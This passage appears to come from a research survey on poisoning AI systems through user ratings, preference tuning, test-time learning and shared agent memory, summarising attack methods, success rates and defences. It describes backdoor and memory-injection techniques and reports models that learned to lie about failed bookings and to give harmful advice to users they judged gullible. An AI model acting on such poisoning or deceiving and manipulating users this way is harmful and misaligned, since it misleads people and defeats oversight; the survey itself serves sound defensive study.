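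One proposed compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median for each feature, so that one extreme rater cannot move the result far. Under extra assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they provide. This may work for paid raters who judge thousands of examples, but it would be harder to use with the public, because the developer would have to estimate each person's preferences from perhaps two or three clicks.

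### Systems that choose by trial and reward

An attacker's false reports can each have more effect when a system uses past ratings to decide what to try next. A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and learns from the reward each choice brings. Websites use such algorithms to pick news articles and advertisements. One common version, ε-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally tries one at random. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and chooses the option with the highest total.

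In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who sees every choice and reward and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. They proved that with high probability the attacker can make either algorithm choose an inferior option in all but a vanishing share of *T* rounds. For ε-greedy, the proof assumes that the algorithm explores less over time, as is usual. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards grows only in proportion to log *T*, which doubles when *T* rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

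The attack requires little tampering because the attacker lowers the rewards of the other options and leaves the inferior option's rewards unchanged. Once the other options' average rewards are low enough, the algorithm rarely tries them, so the attacker has few rewards left to change. Raising the inferior option's rewards instead would mean changing them in almost every round.

In one simulation, an ε-greedy algorithm had two options with average rewards of 0.1 and 0. The attack raised the number of rounds in which it chose the worse option from 6 to 9,994 out of 10,000. The algorithm's chance of exploring in round *t* was 1/*t*, so after trying each option once it would be expected to explore fewer than ten times. The attacker therefore rarely had to act.

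Jun and colleagues assume that each option's unaltered rewards follow a fixed pattern and that the attacker can change anyone's reward by any amount, which a chatbot user cannot do. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody can continually overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, though people can register fake accounts. In their model, attackers can only add ratings, each within the normal range, such as one to five stars.

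The attack still works against UCB. The attackers wait until the algorithm has tried a rival option often enough for its bonus to shrink, then add the lowest possible ratings until the rival's average falls below a safe estimate of their favoured option's average. The number they need follows the same formula as the 11 hostile ratings above, adjusted for the lowest rating on the scale. To lower a rival's average from 4.5 stars to 3, they need three one-star ratings for every four existing ratings.

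After that, the algorithm stops choosing the rival, so honest users no longer see it and cannot correct its rating. UCB's bonus rises while an option goes unused, but so slowly that the time until the next try grows exponentially with the number of ratings the option already has. With enough ratings at the start, that time is longer than the whole run. Zeng and colleagues prove similar results for attackers who can add only a limited batch at a time, and extend the analysis to ε-greedy and another common algorithm.

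They assume that attackers can rate any option at any time, as they can on a restaurant site. A chatbot's users can usually rate only the answers they receive, so attackers would first have to get the chatbot to give the answer they want to suppress. The lowest possible rating must also be far enough below the average for the option they want to promote, so an option that honest users already give one star out of five would be very hard to promote this way.

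### Differentially private training

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data, but it also limits poisoning. A training method is differentially private if changing one item in the data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The developer sets ε, which is unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy. Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

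Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure how far an attack falls short of its goal by a cost *J*, for example the average squared distance between the trained model and the one the attackers want. Changing one item can reduce this cost by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing *k* items, one after another, can therefore reduce it by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), so the attackers are left with a cost of at least

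e^(−*k*ε)*J*.

To reduce the cost to 1/τ of its original value, they must change at least (ln τ)/ε items. With ε = 0.1, they need to change at least 7 items to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. After 100 changed items, the guarantee offers almost no protection, because it only rules out reducing the cost below about 0.005% of its original value.

The theorem assumes that attackers know the whole training set and the method, but not the random noise, so it also covers weaker attackers. It gives a minimum number of items that attackers must change, and they may need to change many more. Ma and colleagues tested attacks on logistic and ridge regression, two standard methods for simple prediction. The attacks achieved less than the theorem allows, but they still worked when they changed enough data. Changing 100 of 1,598 wine records, about 6%, moved a private model towards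 giving a poor wine a high score.

Developers can also use a looser form of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability δ in the definition and gives weaker protection. Under this form, a finite number of changes may be able to reduce a positive cost to zero, which is impossible under the strict form.

### Where language models differ

The guarantee that Ma and colleagues proved would also hold for a language model, because the proof uses only the definition of differential privacy. It would offer little protection to a public chatbot that counts each rating as a separate item, since one person could supply 24 ratings in an afternoon. Treating everything from one account as a single item would help, but a person could still use several fake accounts. Frequent training weakens the guarantee further. If each round has an ε of 0.1 and an account takes part in 100 rounds, simple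 addition gives a combined ε of 10.

The other results need more caution because the rating calculation treats every answer separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training on one question can change its answers to similar ones. Honest ratings on related questions may protect the answer to a rare question, but attackers may also be able to change that answer without ever asking the question.

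Distance is also an unreliable measure of harm. In Kloft and Laskov's filter, the position of the mean determines exactly which requests get through, but a language model's parameters have no such simple relation to what it writes. A small change to them might reverse one answer and leave almost all the others the same. A developer can therefore use the limit of 2*kC*/*N* to work out how far the average update can move, but not to predict how the model will behave afterwards.

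The bandit results require a fixed set of options that the algorithm can try repeatedly. But a language model can write an almost endless number of answers, and how good each one is depends on the question. The theory would fit better if an operator used a bandit algorithm to choose between a few versions of a chatbot. Attackers could then rate the better versions badly until the system stopped offering them.

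Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) comes closer to real practice by analysing direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. If the attackers supply all the data and the model scores outputs by a weighted sum of fixed features, the number of examples they need grows at most with the square of the distance they want to move the model's parameters. Real language models learn their own features, and attackers have to compete with honest data, so researchers have had to measure the effect of hostile ratings by experiment.

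## Experiments with manipulated ratings

An ordinary chatbot user has less control over training than most of the attackers in theoretical work. Users choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but the model writes the reply. To teach it something false, they must first get it to give the false answer, and training on their ratings must then change its answers to other people's questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies could change what a language model tells everyone.

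The researchers tried to plant three kinds of content. The first was the made-up fact that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The second was false financial news, such as a report that Apple had cancelled its next iPhone. The third was insecure code that skips the usual check of a website's identity.

### Why an undecided model learns most

Hillel and colleagues argue that a prompt is useful to the attacker if it meets three conditions. It should resemble the question that other people will ask, so that the training carries over. The model should give the false answer often enough for the attacker to have a chance to approve it. But the model shouldn't give that answer every time, because approval would then do little to change its behavior. The best prompt leaves the model about equally likely to give the true answer and the false one.

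A simple case with two possible answers shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the false answer, and write it as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *z* is a number that training can raise or lower. Raising *z* makes the false answer more likely. In basic reinforcement learning, each rated answer changes *z* in proportion to its reward multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of its probability. Suppose that the attacker gives the false answer a reward of 1 and the true answer 0.

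With probability *p*, the model gives the false answer. The slope of ln *p* with respect to *z* is 1 − *p*, so the approval pushes *z* up by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, the model gives the true answer, which earns nothing and leaves *z* alone. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2*p*, which is zero at *p* = 1/2, where the push reaches its maximum of 1/4. At *p* = 0.01 the push is 0.0099, about 1/25 of the maximum, because the attacker rarely sees the false answer. It is equally small at *p* = 0.99, because the model already gives the false answer almost every time. If the attacker also gives the true answer a reward of −1, the average push doubles to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is still largest at *p* = 1/2.

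This calculation is based on the number of attempts. If the attacker can ask as often as they like and rates only the false answers, the effect of each rating is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is largest when the false answer is rare. At *p* = 0.01, one approval has almost twice the effect it has at *p* = 1/2, but the attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to get a false answer, compared with two. An operator that limits ratings but not questions is therefore still somewhat vulnerable to a patient attacker.

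The formula describes the principle, not the exact size of each update in the experiment. Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. KTO also makes the updates smaller as the model moves away from its starting point.

### Two hundred poisoned examples

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of rated answers, which stood in for feedback from honest users. No real users took part, so the researchers put together the prompts, answers and ratings that an attacker would have produced, then trained the model on the mixture.

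To measure the effect, the researchers showed the model a true or harmless statement and a planted one and asked which was correct. The model chose the planted statement about 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the form of the attack.

Hillel and colleagues also measured what an attacker with direct access to the training data could achieve. Such an attacker could skip the special prompts and pair the ordinary question with the false answer. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model then chose the planted statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The attacks that used only prompts and ratings also barely changed the general scores, so an operator relying on such a test before release would have had no reason to suspect either kind of attack.

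The false news stories needed a similar number of poisoned examples. With 250 to 1,000, the model chose the false story 75–87% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Adding 10,000 clean examples did not remove the effect. Mixed with that many clean examples, 250 to 1,000 poisoned ones would make up 2.4% to 9.1% of the training set.

That is a smaller share than in the main experiment, but the clean examples may have done little to counteract the manipulated ratings. They came from a general collection, and probably few of them mentioned Apple's production plans or an emergency rise in interest rates. On a real service, honest users might ask about the same news and reject the false story. The experiment is closer to real conditions for the invented animal, because nobody else would be rating answers about wags. Attackers have the same advantage on rare topics in the rating calculations.

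The model picked the false story 34% of the time before any attack, so choosing a statement from a list is weak evidence that the model would state it unprompted in a conversation. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the first version of the work. It covered one small model, two factual prompts, four headlines and one kind of insecure code. They also could not tell whether commercial providers already filter out such feedback, since most providers reveal little about how they process it.

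### When the model had to write the answer itself

For a later version, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the researchers left out the multiple-choice options and asked the model open questions, such as what a wag is. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer repeated the planted claim or showed subtler signs of it. They checked a large sample of its judgments in preliminary tests and some in the main tests, and agreed with all of them.

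The attack became much weaker. Planted facts and news mostly did not appear in the model's own writing. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers showed the effect. The rate reached 60% for insecure code, perhaps because the attacker needs only one bad setting in an otherwise normal program.

An attacker with direct access to the training data still succeeded on 93% of open questions. Preference tuning can therefore plant a false fact firmly enough for the model to repeat it unprompted. Ordinary users have more difficulty, apparently because the model learns the false fact in response to an unusual prompt and only partly applies it to plain questions. A better prompt might narrow this gap, but Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several kinds of prompt raised success on open questions by only about 2.5%.

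The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation in place of KTO. They report small effects of 11% and 5%, which they call comparable to the KTO results, though the wording leaves some doubt about what these figures measure. They checked their findings on a second model, Qwen 2.5-7B, which is no larger than the first. With GPT-5, a far more capable model, they tested only the first step of the attack. Their prompts produced a fairly even mix of true and false answers, but they had no way to train GPT-5 on the ratings.

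*LLM Hypnosis* claims in its abstract for the 2026 conference that a single user with no special access can cause persistent, system-wide changes. One person could certainly supply 200 ratings, but an attacker who needs thousands would be much easier to notice. Given the open questions, the claim is better supported for insecure code than for facts or news.

### Attackers with other kinds of access

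In an earlier experiment, described in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the attacker wrote both the question and the answer that the model should learn. Instruction tuning trains a model on many examples of tasks with correct responses, and some developers had collected such examples from the public. The attacker wanted the model to classify any text as positive if it mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", even if the text was an insult or a threat.

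About 100 poisoned examples led a model with 3 billion parameters to misjudge 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase, across 13 tasks it had not seen in training. Its performance on other texts did not suffer. The attack still worked 55.6% of the time when every poisoned example was correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not have exposed it.

Larger models were easier to poison in this test. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task that mentioned the phrase, the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was affected least. Its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Operators therefore can't assume that a larger model is either safer or more vulnerable.

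Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, gave the attacker less control. Their attacker is one of the people a company pays to compare a model's answers. This person writes harmful requests that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the secret word triggers. Anyone who knows the word could then get harmful answers to any request, while the model would refuse harmful requests from everyone else.

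The attack has to survive two stages of training. First, the company trains a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Then it trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of pairs. When 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) were poisoned, this fell to 44% on requests with the secret word, so the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than not. It remained accurate on requests without the word.

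Getting the backdoor into the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr say so many were needed partly because the attacker cannot choose what the language model writes in the second stage. The reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model produces one, and the same constraint makes *p*(1 − *p*) small when *p* is near zero. The attack needed fewer poisoned comparisons when the developers trained for longer or the attacker targeted one harmful topic.

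Five per cent is a lot of data for one dishonest worker to supply, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as possibly impractical. That judgement fits a company with many paid annotators, but one visitor might supply 5% of the ratings on an open website with few raters.

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't involve user ratings. Companies also train their models on users' questions, with a reward model scoring the answers. An attacker could look for questions that tend to produce toxic answers that the reward model still scores highly. If these questions mention a particular name, the model learns to associate that name with toxic language.

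When ten simulated users poisoned 1% of the questions, the toxicity score of answers that mentioned the name was between 26.5% and 226.9% higher than a clean model's. These figures don't measure the share of answers that were toxic. Chen and colleagues call such a compromise "potentially inevitable" for any system that trains on users' questions, which goes well beyond what tests on a few small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, can show. Still, an operator that ignores thumbs up and thumbs down may remain exposed if it trains on what people ask.

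| Experiment | What the attacker supplies | Amount of poison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Questions and answers | 100 examples | 92.8% of negative texts with the chosen phrase judged positive |
| Rando and Tramèr | Requests and comparisons of two answers | About 5% of comparisons | A secret word unlocks harmful answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions only | 1% of questions | Toxicity score 26.5–226.9% higher when the chosen name appears |
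| Hillel and colleagues | Questions and ratings of the model's own answers | 200 examples (10%) | Planted statement chosen 51% or 65% of the time, up from 5% |

We can't tell from the table which attack is strongest, because the last column counts different things. But the first and last experiments show how much it helps an attacker to write the answer. Wan and colleagues' attacker changed how a model handled tasks it hadn't been trained on. Hillel and colleagues' attacker used twice as many examples and mostly failed to get a planted fact into the model's own writing.

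Some attackers can only reverse judgements in an existing collection. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that this gives them less freedom than choosing rewards or creating new comparisons, and that the effect of each comparison on the model is harder to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who add new comparisons may need a large number of them. These findings qualify the results of the experiments with 100 or 200 examples. An attack that needs few examples to work on one chosen phrase may need very many to produce a particular change in the model as a whole.

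For some tasks, a developer can also avoid using human preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses a method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking whether a calculation is right. Users don't rate the answers, so they can't submit false ratings. This works for mathematics and for code with good tests, but it would be much harder to write a rule for judging whether a benefits adviser was clear or whether someone in distress got a good reply.

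### Whether the number or the share matters

If an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, a busy service is hard to poison. The attacker would need 10,000 hostile ratings to make up 1% of a million. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of hostile ratings, more honest ratings don't make the attack harder.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added poisoned documents to the text that models are trained on before any tuning on ratings. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more text. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, making the model produce gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared in its input. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of its training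 text was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's.

Hillel and colleagues take this to suggest that manipulation doesn't necessarily get harder as models and datasets grow. But Souly and colleagues studied training documents, in which the attacker writes every word, whereas someone rating a chatbot can only approve or reject what the model has written. The backdoor also depended on a phrase that hardly anyone else would use, so extra clean text did little to counteract it. If the manipulated ratings were about a common subject, more users would give opposing ratings as the service grew.

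The experiments with ratings don't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Wan and colleagues report that 100 poisoned examples sufficed, but the training data for that test held only about 5,000 examples, so about 2% were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr changed the amount of poison within a single dataset, so the number and the share rose together. The false-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues comes closest, because the effect survived when they added clean examples, but 10,000 examples is very few compared with the traffic of a large chatbot. A proper test would keep a few hundred hostile ratings fixed and add hundreds of thousands of honest ones, including some on the same subject.

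The distinction between the number of hostile ratings and their share of the total hardly matters for a small public service. If New York had trained its business chatbot on the 70 ratings it collected in two months, 200 additional hostile ratings would have been enough by the standards of these experiments, and would have made up 74% of the total.

### Manipulation learned from honest ratings

A model can also learn harmful behaviour when nobody is trying to corrupt it, as GPT-4o apparently did from users who preferred flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme case by training models on the approval of simulated users.

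They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. The loop resembles Cursor's, except that simulated users supplied the reactions.

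The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- In conversations like therapy, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drugs.
- In political discussions, they rewarded agreement with their views.
- Some users were unsure whether to take a harmful step, such as skipping necessary medicine, and later rated the conversation more highly if they took it.
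- Others asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system failed and only the model could see the error message.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four tests. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme opinions and left out the dangers of harmful choices. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded. Even users who were not unusually gullible could reward this lie, because they couldn't see what had happened. Anyone using an assistant that acts out of sight would have the same problem.

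It is less plausible that most people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The other 98% preferred sensible advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with almost everyone else.

The model could identify susceptible users because its notes about each user from earlier conversations contained clues. In one comparison, the researchers gave the trained model the same message from two versions of a chef called Mateo, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes made him sound independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When they made him sound gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

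A small minority can have this effect if the model can tell them apart from other users. Suppose that susceptible users rate harmful encouragement +1 and sensible advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that gives everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. Sensible advice therefore scores higher when the model can't distinguish between users. But a model that can identify the susceptible users earns an average of 1 by giving each group what it likes, and the majority's ratings do nothing to discourage this.

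In this example, targeting raises the average rating by only 0.04. An operator comparing two versions of a chatbot by their average ratings might not notice such a small gain, or take it for a modest improvement. The averages would not show that the whole gain came from advice that harmed one user in 50.

The 2% figure depends on how easily the model can recognise susceptible people. Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious clues, such as small differences in the opening message. The model still learned to target susceptible users, though it sometimes had slightly more trouble distinguishing them from others. But half of the users in those tests were susceptible, so the tests do not show that subtle clues would be enough when only 2% of users are susceptible.

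We also don't know how often real people would respond like the simulated ones. The researchers did not test real users because repeated training on them would have been expensive and, in situations like these, possibly unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of people sometimes reward a chatbot for harming them. This assumption is modest, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o makes it more credible. The experiment is better evidence of how training on such ratings affects a chatbot than of how common the ratings are.

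### How the remedies fared

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to every round, using public collections of conversations in which people had marked the safer answer as better. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. This may be because a general lesson about refusing dangerous requests does not contradict the more specific lesson that certain users reward encouragement.

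Before adding the safety examples, the researchers gave their trained models two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding the safety examples improved the therapy model's test results, but it still gave harmful advice to simulated users, so an operator that relied on the benchmark scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

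The second remedy was to filter the conversations before training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each one and rejected those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

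The booking assistant showed that a filter can change a problem instead of removing it. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk people out of booking instead. When one user wondered whether reading subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the unfiltered model invented details of a weekend pass, while the filtered model suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. This looked like considerate advice to the judge, because a conversation can be full of reasonable remarks and still serve only to hide an error. A lie about a booking is more likely to be discovered, since the customer will eventually arrive without a ticket.

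In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, yet the model still became harmful. It learned from the remaining borderline conversations, each of which the judge had accepted. This resembles the slow drift in Kloft and Laskov's filter, except that nobody planned it. The simulated users' approval steadily pushed the model in one direction.

Williams and colleagues found that a judge model could also detect the openly harmful behaviour after training if it read conversations like those used in training. The company that trained the model has those conversations, but outside testers usually do not. Someone who opens a new account to probe the chatbot has no history of seeming gullible, and will probably get the same sensible advice as the other 98%.

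## Experiments with memory and with learning during a conversation

Ratings change a model only when its developer next trains it. A user can affect a system sooner through stored memory or through test-time learning, which updates some of the model's parameters during a conversation. In the experiments below, researchers attacked both in systems they ran themselves.

### A model that updates after every message

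Developers use test-time learning to help a model adapt to its current input. For *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a chat service that uses this method. The main model stays fixed, but each session gets an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that has no effect at first. After answering a message, the service adjusts the adapter to make the model better at predicting the words of that message. The service learns only from the user's messages, not the model's replies, and discards the adapter when the session ends.

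A user's messages therefore stay in the conversation, where they can influence later answers as in any chatbot, and also change the model's parameters. To measure what the updates add, the researchers sent the same 12 messages to two copies of each model. One copy updated after each of the first 11 messages, while the other stayed frozen. The twelfth message was a harmful request, which neither copy trained on.

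They did this for 100 harmful requests and four openly available models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a successful attack. Its scores matched human labels on 96% of 200 answers, and all eight mistakes were harmless answers counted as harmful.

| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, updating | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, updating |
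|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

In the "best of ten" columns, an attack counted as a success if at least one of ten answers to the final request was harmful. Updating raised the success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points with one answer and 22.25 points with ten. The choice of model mattered more than updating, since Llama gave fewer harmful answers while updating than either Qwen model gave while frozen.

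The researchers then let the updating copies answer the attack messages but learn from other text. They tried harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on a different topic, and ordinary instructions. With each of these, the attacks' success rate stayed within 8 points of the frozen copy's for one answer and within 11 points for ten. Most of the rise therefore came from learning from the attack messages. Updating also did not consistently help two other published jailbreak methods that use several messages.

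Some of the damage came from the conversation itself, which contained earlier replies that the updates had changed. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the conversation but reset the adapter just before the final request. Success with one answer fell from 73% to 60%, close to the frozen copy's 59%. With ten answers, it fell only from 85% to 80%, well above the frozen copy's 67%. An operator who resets the parameters during a session should therefore clear the conversation too.

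The adapter's effect was narrow. Without any earlier conversation, the adapted model complied with the final request of its own session 8% of the time. It complied with the final requests of the other 99 sessions 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. Other users did not face this small increase, because the service discarded each adapter at the end of its session. Based on the 2.1% rate, one attacker's updates may have little effect on other users even if an operator kept the adapter and used it for everyone, but Feng and colleagues did not test what happens when updates from many sessions build up.

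They also tested two ways of catching the attack. A separate safety model read each message and flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. By then the adapter had usually learned from several attack messages, but the operator could still end the session and discard the adapter. They ran this screen only on attacks, so they did not measure how many honest conversations it would interrupt.

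The other method examined the parameters, checking whether the updates had raised the probability the model assigned to a fixed set of harmful answers. On Qwen3-8B it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Choosing a new threshold from examples of attacks and ordinary conversations did not help. A version that checked every update separately flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of 400 ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues explain that the adapter mainly increased compliance with a single request, so a check based on many different harmful answers could not detect this.

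### Planting entries in a shared memory

Some AI agents save each question along with the steps they took to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent finds the most similar saved records and adds them to the prompt as examples to follow. If all users share the same saved records, a record from one person's question can become an example for answering someone else's.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this just by asking questions. The attacker could not edit the agent's memory or change other users' questions, so the attacker had to get the agent to write and save the bad records itself. In one test, the agent looked up hospital records, and the attacker wanted anyone asking about one patient to receive another patient's data.

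For each of nine pairs of patients, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions, each in several versions, with 50 harmless, unrelated questions, then asked 30 new questions about the targeted patient. They ran similar tests with medicines, an online shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record worked, and 76.8% of the later questions produced the result the attacker wanted. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for patients to 98.9% for the shopping agent when it ran on GPT-4o.

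The medical and shopping agents handled unrelated questions about as well as before the attack, so a general quality test would not have revealed it. The shopping agent saved a record only when the purchase had gone as the user wanted, but this check offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

*MemPoison* (2026), a later set of tests on ten agents, found that poisoned memories moved between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target, and it gives no sign that any of the ten resisted well. Entries that arrived through tools or from other agents did more harm than those from users' own messages. An operator that lets an assistant save notes from web pages or emails therefore has to protect the assistant's memory against people who never use it.

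### Memories that already hold honest entries

The memories in the first of these experiments were nearly empty, whereas an agent in regular use would have saved thousands of honest records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patients, but stayed above 80% for medicines and above 95% for the shopping agent. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so honest records about other patients can crowd out the planted ones.

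Two later studies seem to disagree about how much honest records help. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent with one pair of patients. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six honest records in the memory, the rates fell to about 7% and zero. When the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three, they rose to 38% and 27%. The researchers concluded that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with millions of records.

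Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAFIA*, filled the memories of several agents with between 2,000 and 5,842 legitimate records and ran the original attack again. That attack still succeeded 60% of the time for patients and 66% for medicines, but only 9% for shopping and 30% for an agent that writes software. A new attack by the same researchers succeeded more often in all four settings, between 59% and 93% of the time.

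The way an agent searches its memory explains part of the disagreement. Sunil and colleagues' agent used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Chen and colleagues mainly compared texts by meaning. When they switched to edit distance, planted records appeared among the four retrieved for fewer than 4% of questions about the targeted patients. With their usual method, the figure was 75% for the original attack and 93% for the new one. But edit distance is a crude way to search, because it can miss a useful record that words the same question differently.

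The memories also differed in content. Two of the six honest records in Sunil and colleagues' test were about the targeted patient. Chen and colleagues removed every honest record about the patients they planned to attack, so the thousands that remained all concerned other people.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that *m* planted records and *h* honest ones concern the same patient, that all are equally similar to a new question, and that the agent retrieves *k* of them. On average,

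*km*/(*m* + *h*)

of the retrieved records are planted. With two planted records, two honest ones and *k* = 3, the average is 1.5. With 90 planted records, the number of attempts that Chen and colleagues allowed for each pair of patients, two honest ones and *k* = 4, it is 3.9. The total size of the memory does not appear in the formula. In practice, records about other patients also compete if their wording is close enough, but a large memory gives much less protection to a patient whom nobody has asked about before. Rarely rated answers are easy to poison for a similar reason.

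The number of planted records may not be the main reason the studies disagree, because doubling it from two to four made little difference in Sunil and colleagues' test. The studies also used different models. To settle the question, researchers would need to attack a large memory that holds many honest records about the target and compare several ways of searching it.

### Checking entries before the agent uses them

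Screening worked less well for memory than for test-time learning. Chen and colleagues had a language model check each message for signs of manipulation. The model flagged 68% to 83% of the original attack's messages and cut that attack's success rate to 15% or less. It flagged at most 7.4% of the new attack's messages, and the new attack still succeeded 57% to 91% of the time.

A safety model can often recognise a request for something dangerous, but a note saying that one patient's data is stored under another patient's number is harmful only if it is false, and hospitals sometimes have good reason to merge two records. When Chen and colleagues told a checker what to look for, it caught every version of their attack but also flagged all 24 legitimate notes about merged records. To tell false notes from legitimate ones, an operator would need other information, such as who wrote the note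 and whether that person had the authority to write it.

Sunil and colleagues tried giving each entry a trust score before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, which kept poisoned entries out but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 the highest possible score.

An operator can also check the records an agent has retrieved for any that lead to different reasoning from the rest. When Chen and colleagues tested one such tool, it flagged the records they had planted in 76% of their appearances, but it also flagged honest records in 45% of theirs.

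### Harmless entries that cause errors

Shared memory can mislead people even when nobody attacks it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a medical agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When another user asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, the agent gives the wrong number without warning.

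The researchers wrote a set of such local conventions and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could otherwise do correctly. They tested two medical databases and a workplace messaging system. The saved conventions changed 57% to 71% of the later results. These rates would be much lower across all of an agent's work, because the researchers chose tasks that the conventions were likely to affect.

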